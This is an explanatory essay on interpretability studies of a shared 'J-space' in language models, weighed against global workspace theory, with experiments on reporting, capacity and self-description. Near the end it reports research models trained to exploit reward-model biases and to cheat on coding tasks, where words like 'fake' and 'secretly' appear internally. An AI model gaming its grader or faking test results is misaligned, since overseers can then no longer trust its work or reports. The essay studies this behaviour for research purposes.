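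Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers were essentially absent from the J-lens when the model only had to break lines. They were more common when it had to give the count, and most common when it had to find the first letter, which required keeping the count for a further step. Both kinds of answer changed to match the swap, but the line breaks did not.

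For the line breaks, the failed swap is weak evidence because the J-space contained no numbers to replace. The model put the breaks in the right places even without them, which is better evidence. The J-lens may have missed a count stored in some other form, but that form can't be the one that controlled the answers, because the J-lens could read that one. In the language experiment, the failed swap is the main evidence because the J-space did contain the label to be changed.

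Gurnee and colleagues compare the line breaks with the guesses of blindsight patients. The comparison fits the line-break task but not the model's abilities as a whole, because the model can report the count when asked for it, while blindsight patients can't report what they saw even when asked. The count is more like the feeling of a collar against the neck, which people can describe when asked. Both experiments used few passages, and neither is among the replications that Nanda describes.

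### Labels that appear when a question needs them

Questions bring other properties of a text into the J-space in the same way. The label "adjective" appeared when the model had to name the next word's part of speech, but not when it only had to supply the word. Similarly, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense with no sign of "past" in the J-lens, but "past" appeared when the researchers asked when the events took place.

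Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for dialect, formality, tone and grammatical number. For example, the model continued a passage written in British spelling with "colour". The passage was identical under both questions, so the difference in the J-lens must have come from the question.

This suggests that a model represents a property separately from the property's name. To test this, the researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They then measured the J-lens score for "python" and the score from a probe, a direction in the activations that separates real Python code from other code, after removing the probe's J-space component. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each.

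Instructing the model to imagine a property typically raised the J-lens score for the property's name by several standard deviations, but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, but "past" remained far down the J-lens list. So the presence or absence of the name in the J-space does not reliably show whether the text has the property. If a model's reports depend on the name, as the swap experiments suggest, then what it says about a text can differ from how it processes the text.

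### Removing the strongest J-lens vectors

Each of these experiments changed a single concept. To find out which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they weren't simply deleting the word the model was about to output. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

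The ablation affected predictions of ordinary text much less. The predictions it did change had often depended on something the text only implied, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

The researchers then tested fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
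| Little or none, even with the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
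| Much smaller with written working than without | School maths problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Writing out intermediate steps probably protects a model's performance from the ablation because the model can keep its intermediate results in the text. A model that has to answer immediately must keep them in its activations, and the ablation removes much of the J-space that would hold them.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space to work out abstract features of a context and generate content that depends on them. But in all five tasks where performance held up, the model can choose from a few options or copy from the text, while in the seven where it collapsed, the model has to produce its own answer. Removing vectors tied to words might just make it harder for the model to find the right words. Keeping the likely next tokens only partly prevents this, because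 the ablation could still remove a word the model would have used later in the sentence.

The maths results count against this explanation, since written solutions require the model to produce much more text but were more robust. A better test would be to ask the model the same trivia questions with and without a list of possible answers. If the ablation did little harm when the model had a list, it would be impairing the model's ability to produce the answer rather than its knowledge.

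### Descriptions of experience

Language models sometimes describe having experiences, which could be based on something in their internal state or confabulated. To test whether these descriptions depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from only the first third of the workspace layers, because larger ablations tended to make the replies incoherent. Another model graded how experiential the language was.

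The score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Changes of the same size in other directions left the score close to normal. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a more mechanical and detached style. The score fell less for direct questions, such as what it was like to be the model at that moment. The researchers left out Haiku 4.5 because it became incoherent before its descriptions changed in this way.

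The ablation had the same effect on descriptions of other people. The models described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, and someone waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. After the ablation, the descriptions were still detailed and about that person, but they read more like a log of events. Short stories also lost experiential language, but their quality fell only slightly.

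Removing J-space content took the same kind of experiential language out of the models' descriptions of themselves and of an imaginary person. A model has no private access to an imaginary person's feelings, so the effect on self-descriptions isn't evidence that they accurately describe anything inside the model. During the models' normal self-descriptions, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58 per cent of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17 per cent. Removing concepts like these would probably make any description less experiential, whoever it was about.

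### An explanation that doesn't match the method

Sometimes a model gives an answer and then describes the wrong method for reaching it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated that the answer was around 92, while another part used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

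The explanation is partly right, since the model did use the last digits. But it describes a sequence of steps, including carrying a digit, when the model had combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation. Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices. If so, an explanation from one of these models that described carrying a digit would also be wrong.

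The J-space experiments suggest why an accurate explanation might be unavailable. While Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues tried changing different parts of the calculation in the J-space.

| Swap | Answer that became more likely |
|---|---|
| 4 or 17 for another number | Essentially no effect |
| 21 for 63 | 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "Doubled" for "tripled" | 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7 |
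| 42 for 63 | 70, which is 63 + 7 |

The result of the first addition, 21, was in the J-space, and later steps used it. But changing the J-space representations of the numbers being added made no difference, so the model apparently did that addition outside the J-space. In this respect, the model is much like a person who knows that 2 times 7 is 14 but can't say how they got it. The comparison with the 2025 study is indirect because the studies used different models and different sums.

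This doesn't explain why the model gave a wrong explanation instead of saying that it didn't know. The most likely reason is that its training text contains many explanations of the school method. People also explain things they have no access to. Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they chose, and then give reasons for a choice they didn't make. They think something similar happens in the J-space but say it isn't yet well documented.

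### The same fact in two slots

A model can also store the same fact in two forms and use only one of them to answer direct questions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how language models keep track of several people or things at once, mostly using Qwen3-32B, an open model. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character's description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to recover from it the trait of every character described so far.

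The probe allowed for the possibility that the model represents a trait differently in different places. If $h$ is the activation at some position, the probe predicts the trait of character $e$ as

$$p_e = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_k \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^\top h\right), \qquad \alpha_e = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h)$$

Each matrix $W_k$ reads traits in one format, which Bogdan and Lindsey call a slot. The matrix $R_e$ sets the weights $\alpha_{e,k}$, which determine how much the probe relies on each slot for that character at that position. Training fits all these matrices together, so the researchers didn't have to specify the formats in advance.

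One slot contained the trait of the character being described, and another contained the trait of the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11). For example, if a story says that Alice is tall and then describes Bob, the activations for Bob's description also encode that Alice is tall, but in a different format from the one in Alice's description.

The model uses both slots to identify who came after Alice, or to detect that neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. To answer whether anyone in the story is tall, or to name the tall person, it uses only the current-character slot in the activations for Alice's description. A probe can also find the answer in the activations for Bob's description, but the model doesn't use that copy for these questions.

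This usually does no harm, because the model can still find the usable copy. Problems arise when the model must store two facts at the same position, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes become clear only at the last word. Open models performed close to chance on such sentences, and GPT-4o also did poorly. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could handle them, perhaps because they store such facts differently.

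Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with information inside and outside the J-space. However, the probe doesn't measure the J-space, so the current-character slot may lie inside or outside it. The result does show that finding a fact in a model's activations isn't enough to conclude that the model can report it from there.

### Whether "automatic" is more than a label

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks automatic if they don't depend on the J-space, and suggest this as a working definition of automatic processing in a language model. The definition is clear, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. To test that claim, researchers need another way to decide which tasks are automatic.

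Continuing a Spanish passage requires Spanish words and grammar, but the model never has to name the language. To name a Spanish author, however, it must combine the language with an operation that only the question specifies. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the context calls for. This criterion depends on the task, so experiments could prove it wrong. They chose tasks where the distinction was clear, though, and say they can't predict which other tasks will need the J-space.

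The fourteen-task test shows how hard such predictions are. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, but without its strongest J-lens vectors the model did badly on trivia questions, though it did well on multiple-choice exam questions. Human intuition isn't a reliable guide either. People check deliberately whether a passage switches languages, and the model has to report the result, yet swapping the language label had almost no effect on its answer.

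The model's wiring might provide an independent test. Nanda suggests that a concept may not use the shared format if only one circuit produces it and only one other circuit reads it. Researchers could look for tasks that rely on such private connections, then check whether the model can still do them with the J-space removed. They could also measure how often a task occurs in the training text, which should predict whether the task needs the J-space if practice makes tasks automatic. Line breaks are very common in training text, but a model presumably rarely has to give the first letter of a character count.

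One prediction of this kind comes from conditioning experiments, in which people learn that one stimulus signals another, such as a tone that signals a puff of air to the eye. People can learn this without awareness if the two stimuli overlap in time, but Dehaene and Naccache say that they need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. At their suggestion, Jack Lindsey designed a version for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, sequences that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were next to each other. The result could have been different, because attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier words even across a gap.

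## Whether this organisation is a global workspace

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims of very different strength that the experiments described so far could support. Each claim includes the one before it.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Privileged set | The model can report, control and reason with some of its representations, unlike most of the others |
| Privileged stream | Those representations form a unified whole, because shared mechanisms govern what enters and how it affects the rest of the model |
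| Workspace in the theory's full sense | The stream also connects specialised modules that work in parallel, has a limited capacity, broadcasts to every module and influences what enters it next |

They find the evidence for a privileged set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive but inconclusive. They think some features of the full theory are missing but still accept the name "global workspace". Gurnee and colleagues also claim only a partial match, in which the J-space serves many of the functions of a workspace but shares only some of the brain's architecture.

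### A privileged set

Evidence for a privileged set of representations must show that a model reports and reasons with them but not with others that carry the same information. The swap and clamp experiments showed this for a range of single-word concepts. Nanda is not convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space's structure, but thinks even sceptics should accept that models have some space of this kind.

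The J-space may have different boundaries from the set of representations that the model actually makes widely available. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call this hypothetical set the "W-space". It might contain one representation of dogs where the J-lens has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". It might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that has something done to it, which no single token can express. An experiment on the J-space could therefore count one concept several times and miss another. Privileged representations would still exist, but it would be harder to say how many the model can hold at once.

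### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues report four numbers that bear on capacity. They differ widely because they measure different things.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 25 | J-lens vectors active at one position and layer |
| Under 10 per cent | Share of the activation's variance that these vectors explain |
| About six | Unrelated words present at one position, across all the workspace layers |
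| One or two | Unrelated words present at one position in a single layer |

The researchers got the first figure by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The number of vectors was near zero in the first third of the model and levelled off at about 25 in the workspace layers. The second figure is the variance these vectors explained beyond what random directions would. It measures the J-space's share of the activation, not the number of concepts, because one strong vector can explain as much variance as many weak ones.

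A set of 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts, because one word in the input can bring up several related words. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

To count separate items, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words were in the J-lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared somewhere in the workspace layers, however long the list became. A single layer had only one or two, so different layers held different words. When the words came from one category, almost the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the J-lens can only display as words that belong to it.

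New topics displaced old ones. After eight animals, a single colour word displaced most of them. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed for its whole block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting, so the change of topic cleared it rather than delay alone.

These lists are an imperfect test of capacity because the model never had to use the earlier words. It may keep six words when the task doesn't require them, but be able to hold more. Dehaene and Naccache asked for a more demanding test, in which the model does two things at once. In people, attending to one thing can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds or prevent it, as when viewers fail to notice someone in a gorilla costume.

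Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test in which the model copied a sentence while doing two silent tasks. When both tasks were to think about a topic, such as citrus fruits or farm animals, and one topic appeared in the J-lens, the other appeared at the same token in 46 per cent of cases. This was close to the 53 per cent expected if they didn't interfere. When one of the tasks was a calculation, the topic and the answer shared a token in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with an expected 29 per cent. With the second task, the answer also ranked highly somewhere in the reply in fewer trials, 72 per cent instead of 95.

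The model can think about two topics at once with little interference, but a calculation competes with other content. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, but doubt that the limits match those of people, who can typically hold three or four items in working memory. Training seems to have produced a limit that the architecture doesn't impose.

### Signs of a unified stream

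Competition for space suggests that the contents belong to one system. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are cautious about this inference, because concepts that the J-lens can't name would be missing from every count. They give more weight to multi-step reasoning, in which earlier contents determine later ones. For example, when researchers replaced 21 with 63 partway through a calculation, the rest of the calculation used 63. This shows that one item can shape the next, but not that everything in the J-space jointly influences what enters it.

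The weights provide some evidence of shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues sorted autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely they matched the J-space, then found the feature that best matched each MLP neuron's input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the group closest to the J-space accounted for up to 42 per cent, and the furthest group for 6 per cent. Output weights were skewed in the same direction, but most strongly in the late workspace layers. Many neurons therefore seem to read from the J-space soon after its contents form, and writing to it seems most common as the model prepares its output.

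The biggest gap in the case for a stream is how content enters the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism, although their experiments show that a question can change what enters. In the full theory, the workspace's current contents help select the next ones. A transformer could do this if J-space content steered attention, so the researchers measured how strongly J-space directions connect to different parts of the attention heads. The connections were strong for the weights that determine what information a head moves, and weaker, though still above the random level, for the weights that determine which positions it attends to. J-space content is thus a large part of what attention carries, but it may have less influence over what attention selects.

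### Ignition

In the neuronal version of the theory, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by giving the model words that were partly one country and partly another. They took a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and replaced the vector for the country at the end with a blend:

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

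Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for two countries, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of country A. The researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the activation $h_\alpha$ lay on the line between the activations for the two unblended countries:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

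This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed on the blend unchanged, a word that was 40 per cent A would have a share of about 0.4.

The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the share instead stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes where the workspace layers begin.

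The researchers also looked at the most ambiguous blend for each pair, where a model that preserved the ambiguity would have shares near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the J-space part of the activation had mostly settled on one country or the other, depending on the sentence. Many of the remainders still had shares near 0.5 at that depth, but they also settled on one country in later layers.

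The sharp switch resembles ignition, but there is a less interesting explanation. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that blending inputs generally produces stable regions with sharp boundaries in a model's middle layers. Real text never contains a word that is 40 per cent one country, so training favours treating such an input as a noisy version of one word. A network could clean up its input in this way without having a workspace. One test would be to hold the J-space at its ambiguous value and see whether the remainder still settles on a country. If it did, the J-space would not be causing the commitment.

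The experiment also varied which country the word represented, not how strong the signal was. Every blend contained a full-strength word, and by layer 38 the J-lens showed one of the two countries even for the most ambiguous blends. In people, ignition concerns whether a faint stimulus reaches the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache therefore propose showing an image at gradually increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. Their theory predicts that the response in earlier layers will grow steadily with contrast, while the J-space will switch on at a threshold. At that threshold, the J-space should respond fully on some runs and hardly at all on others. A model computes essentially the same activations each time it gets the same input, so the runs would need different surrounding text or a little added noise.

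In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) varied signal strength by hiding or corrupting words in the input to small open models. Rahbar trained a probe on each layer to detect linguistic information and measured how suddenly its accuracy rose from one layer to the next. The steepness averaged 130 in ordinary transformers and 69 in Mamba, a type of model without attention. This measures steepness across layers, whereas ignition is a sudden change as the stimulus gets stronger. Rahbar predicted that stronger signals and larger models would produce steeper rises, but neither prediction held. The steepness values are also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula for the width of the transition, a steepness of 130 means that most of the rise takes place within about 0.03 of a layer, which probes placed one layer apart can't resolve.

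### Modules

In the theory, the workspace connects modules that each do a sophisticated job largely on their own. Dehaene and Naccache write that training separates modules from a workspace in Claude. This claim goes further than the evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with specific functions.

The model can break lines correctly without using the J-space. This is equally consistent with a line-breaking module and with a loose collection of components that also take part in many other tasks. To tell these apart, researchers would have to identify the components, check whether they work without help from others, and find out whether they receive information from the J-space when a task requires it.

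Without modules, it is hard to say what "global" broadcast means. In the brain as the theory describes it, the broadcast goes to a definite set of modules. Each module as a whole receives it, even if some computations inside the module ignore it. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead have many circuits that vary widely in sophistication, some of which neither read the workspace nor belong to a larger system that does. The J-space would then have broad influence without reaching every circuit. They also point out that the modular picture of the human brain is itself contested and probably idealised.

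### Recurrence and its substitutes

A single pass through a transformer has none of the loops that sustain the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues call this the weakest part of their analogy, but they describe two ways a model might do without these loops.

A transformer can use its depth to imitate a recurrent process for as many steps as it has suitable layers. If a recurrent network repeatedly applies the same function $f$ to its state, the state after three steps is $f(f(f(x)))$. A network with three layers that each compute $f$ gives the same result without a loop. The multi-step arithmetic results suggest that the model uses its depth in roughly this way, since the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers.

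The other substitute is the model's own output. A model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. But each step has to pass through a single token, whereas the brain can develop a thought through many cycles without putting it into words.

Attention also changes the workspace's role. A person has to keep a thought active or risk losing it, but a model can use attention to retrieve any representation from earlier in the text, provided an earlier layer computed it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect the J-space's contents to change more abruptly from word to word.

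Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, compared recordings from the cortex during decisions with activations from five language models working out multi-step answers. The study separated changes driven by input from changes generated by the system's own activity. Internally generated change dominated in every brain recording, while input-driven change dominated in all five models. The internally generated part grew stronger as the brain committed to a perceptual decision. The models showed nothing similar and committed to an answer only at the output layer.

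This can be reconciled with the blended-country experiment, where the model settled on an interpretation of one input word less than halfway through, because Thornhill measured commitment to an answer. In the arithmetic example, too, the final answer reached the top of the J-lens only in the last few layers.

Thornhill also compared recurrent and feedforward networks with equal accuracy and found that the measure differed between them. The difference between brains and models therefore probably reflects their architecture rather than the tasks. This doesn't show that a system needs recurrence to make information reportable. Thornhill names the gap between committing to a decision and conscious access as the study's central limitation. Recurrence doesn't seem to be enough for reporting either, since the looped model Huginn reported none of the concepts that Wang and Reid injected into it.

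### The neuroscientists' case and their tests

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark for research on consciousness because it provides a mechanistic, testable version of their hypothesis. They are most interested in the fact that nobody designed it. Engineers have built workspaces into networks before, but here one seems to have emerged because it was useful. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on them.

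They list five parallels with the human workspace:

- The model can report what is in the J-space.
- Its capacity is limited.
- It has unusually broad connections to the rest of the network.
- Many different computations can use the same content.
- Deliberate reasoning depends on it, while automatic processing does not.

The first is not independent evidence, because the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's output. The last two are the strongest evidence, because they come from experiments that could easily have turned out differently.

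They also list many differences. Besides those in ignition, capacity and recurrence, they note that the J-space has no dedicated neurons. Its directions use the same units as everything else, whereas they expect the brain to have specialised cells with long connections. They consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. A model also has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and nothing like the brain's mechanisms for wakefulness.

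Dehaene and Naccache proposed going beyond a list of resemblances by giving Claude tests that researchers use on people. One test compares naming something with deliberately avoiding it, because people can give a primed answer without awareness, while avoiding it is a mark of conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 passages that each implied a concept, and the intact model could correctly name or avoid the concept in all of them. As described earlier, removing the concept's vector from the early workspace layers impaired avoiding the concept but not naming it. Removing a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so general disruption can't explain the result. This is the best of the new tests, because the theory predicted a specific difference, and removing a vector that merely promoted a word would have had the opposite effect.

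The conditioning test is less conclusive. Removing J-space content harmed predictions only when other words separated the first word from the last, but the two conditions differ in more than the gap. When "river" always directly follows "violin", a model can find the previous "violin" in the text and copy the next word. That shortcut fails when other words intervene, so the model needs a different kind of computation. A fairer comparison would use two sequences that need the same computation over different distances.

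A third proposal, the local-global test, uses sequences such as AAAAB. After four As, a listener going by the local pattern would expect another A, but someone who has heard the whole sequence several times expects a B. The brain can track local patterns even during sleep or coma, but Dehaene and Naccache say that tracking the global pattern depends on consciousness. Language models are so good at continuing repeated patterns that correctly predicting the B would be little evidence of a global workspace. A more useful test would be to remove J-space content and see whether only the global prediction gets worse.

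Whether the J-space also represents confidence and errors is an open question. If it does, that would be evidence of self-monitoring (C2) in addition to availability (C1). In one early hint, "damn" and words about failure appeared in the J-lens when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. The model may have detected its own failure, or such words may just often follow an instruction like that in stories.

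### Working memory as a rival description

Nanda explains the same findings without global workspace theory. A model that solves a problem in several steps within one pass has to store the intermediate results in the residual stream, the only connection between one layer and the next. If many circuits can produce a concept and many others can use it, it is efficient for them all to represent it the same way, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of a program. Words are a natural basis for this shared format because in some contexts the model will go on to say the concept. Nanda calls the result a "working memory" and takes no firm position on whether it is analogous to a global workspace. To Nanda, the analogy did seem to make useful predictions, but it is easy to read too much into a match found after the fact.

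Tait (2026) argues in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that "working memory" is the only accurate name for this organisation. For Tait, a global workspace requires parallel units that compete to submit information, a central store that selects one item at a time, and a broadcast back to the same units, after which the cycle repeats. A standard transformer can't do this within one pass, because each layer runs only once. It can hold information temporarily while processing it, even if that information never appears in the output, and Tait thinks the J-lens reveals only this.

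Tait is right that the cycle is missing, and anyone who considers it essential to the theory should reject the name. But Tait also describes the J-space as all the spaces between the layers, a description that fits the whole residual stream. The J-space is a small part of that stream, and it differs from the rest in that reports and flexible reasoning depend on it much more. "Working memory" doesn't fit perfectly either, because human working memory keeps information available over several seconds, and in a transformer attention largely does that job.

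Nanda's argument raises the deeper worry that models may match global workspace theory too easily. Almost any capable network would benefit from storing intermediate results in a shared format. If that is enough for a workspace, we learn little from finding one except that the model can reason in steps.

The two descriptions make some different predictions. A store for intermediate results doesn't have to be the only source of reports, but holding the J-space fixed almost eliminated the influence of everything else on what the model reported. The J-space is also small and loses its old contents when the topic changes, and such a store doesn't have to do either. These findings favour the workspace description, although a designer might also limit the size of an ordinary working memory. An all-or-none response to signal strength would be stronger evidence, because storing intermediate results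 doesn't require one. Evidence that the J-space coordinates separate modules would be stronger still.

### Which disagreements affect reportability

Some of these disputes don't affect what a model can report, such as whether the J-space uses dedicated neurons and whether "workspace" or "working memory" is the better name. Tait worries that the name "workspace" encourages people to treat a cognitive process as evidence of consciousness. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Even if that objection is correct, researchers can still test whether changing a representation changes a report.

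If the accessible representations form a unified stream, a model's ability to reason with a piece of information is good evidence that it can also report it. If the representations became accessible in different ways and don't form a unified stream, researchers need to test each one separately. Qwen can reason with swapped-in concepts but never reports injected ones, which is a reason not to assume that every model has a unified stream.

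How researchers should question a model depends on whether concepts enter the J-space through ignition, which is all-or-none, or gradually. If entry is all-or-none, a concept that fails to enter should be missing from every kind of report. But if concepts can enter weakly, the model might be able to choose the right answer from a short list without being able to name it unprompted, and a single open question would underestimate what it can report.

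The lack of recurrence limits what a model can explain afterwards. The workspace layers at later positions have no access to what the last few layers computed at an earlier position. If those last layers determine which word the model produces, the model can later access the word and any intermediate results that earlier layers stored, but not the final steps that produced the word.

The most important unknown is how information enters the J-space, because information counts as reportable if a question can bring it there. Questions can do this for properties of a text, such as its language or the length of its lines. A question could do the same for a property of the model itself only if some activation already represented that property.

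## What the account predicts about learned tendencies

Nearly everything researchers have swapped or injected in the J-space has been temporary, such as the representation of a sport, a country or the running total of a sum. A learned tendency lasts until further training changes it, and the weights that store it never enter the residual stream. A model therefore needs an activation that represents the tendency to describe it without relying on anything the model has read or written about itself.

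The predictions here about particular tendencies are derived from the workspace account. They are not reported results, though several experiments bear on individual steps of the derivation.

### From weights to activations

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, shows the problem on a small scale. A common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. In the smallest version, the add-on to a layer consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$. If $x$ is the layer's input, then, apart from a fixed scaling factor, the add-on changes the layer's output by

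$$\Delta h = (a \cdot x)\,b$$

The add-on writes $b$, scaled by $a \cdot x$, into the residual stream. The stream never contains $a$, so later layers receive the rule's effect but not the rule.

Suppose $b$ represents risk and $x$ has three numbers. The first is always 1, the second is 1 if the text contains a trigger phrase, and the third is 1 if the model has to choose between two options. The table shows how much of $b$ each of three made-up models would add.

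| Input | $x$ | Model 1: $a$ = (2, 0, 0) | Model 2: $a$ = (0, 0, 2) | Model 3: $a$ = (0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two lotteries | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same choice after the trigger phrase | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "How do you feel about risk?" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 make the same choices on every lottery, but when someone asks about risk, only Model 1 has the learned representation among its activations. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell which model can describe its habit.

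Real models can also behave alike but describe themselves differently. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose products, such as washing machines, for fictional characters. They produced 32 pairs of models in which both chose as the character would, but only one could accurately describe the preferences behind the choices.

### Five conditions

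A model can state a tendency from the inside if:

1. some activation represents the tendency as a whole, and not just its separate effects;
2. that activation is present when someone asks the question, and not only when the behaviour occurs;
3. it is in a format that the model can turn into words;
4. it reaches the position where the model forms its answer, in a layer that can still use it;
5. the model's trained way of answering lets it through.

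A model might make many small adjustments that add up to a tendency without representing what they have in common. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. They tried it on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The model's descriptions covered 16 of 52 such behaviours but never mentioned the aim of getting high grades.

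The model may still have represented its hidden goal. In a model with the same kind of hidden objective, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens at the start of replies to all sorts of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?". The add-on could have missed the goal because its training covered only one behaviour per model.

Other representations appear only during certain tasks. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, but not on unrelated prompts. If someone asked this model about its character in a normal chat, the relevant representation would probably be missing.

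The format matters because reports depend on the J-space, and a signal that passes between just two circuits may never enter it.

A representation can also form too late in the network to be useful, because earlier layers can't read it. Atkinson and colleagues found evidence that depth matters when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers led to much more accurate self-descriptions than training the later layers as well. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can only use preferences stored in early enough layers.

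Finally, post-training teaches models how to talk about themselves, and this can hide information that has met every other condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes work on how models detect tampering with their activations. In that work, some features produce "no" by default unless earlier features carrying evidence of tampering suppress them. The way a model talks about itself also switches with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, as *As a Language Model* (2026) reports. Adding a single direction to the activations had the same effect without the template.

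### A model trained on risky choices

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some versions of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to always choose the risky option in many made-up scenarios, and others to always choose the safe one. The training examples did not label the options as risky or safe, but the fine-tuned models could still identify themselves as one or the other.

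Wang and colleagues found that an add-on in a single layer worked as well as add-ons in every layer, and that it added a vector in nearly the same direction each time. They then trained a single fixed vector from scratch, with no add-on, and it did at least as well. They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of risk, which fine-tuning activated. If the model had instead learned a separate rule for each kind of scenario, it would have had nothing general to report.

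One test of whether the add-on was active outside lottery questions compared what it wrote while the model read a training example with what it wrote while the model read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The two directions were almost parallel. The measure ignores strength and sign, so by itself it doesn't show that the add-on always wrote the same amount. The success of the fixed vector is better evidence, because a fixed vector can't depend on the question.

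The vector was also partly readable as words. For a model trained to play safe, the logit lens showed "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". In the fixed-vector version, Wang and colleagues added the vector at the last position before the answer, so the information didn't have to move there from an earlier part of the text, as it might in other cases.

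The remaining issue is how the model answers. Asked an open question about its attitude to risk, a chat model might say that it has no preferences. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task but asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and allowed only a one-word reply, which leaves little room for a standard disclaimer.

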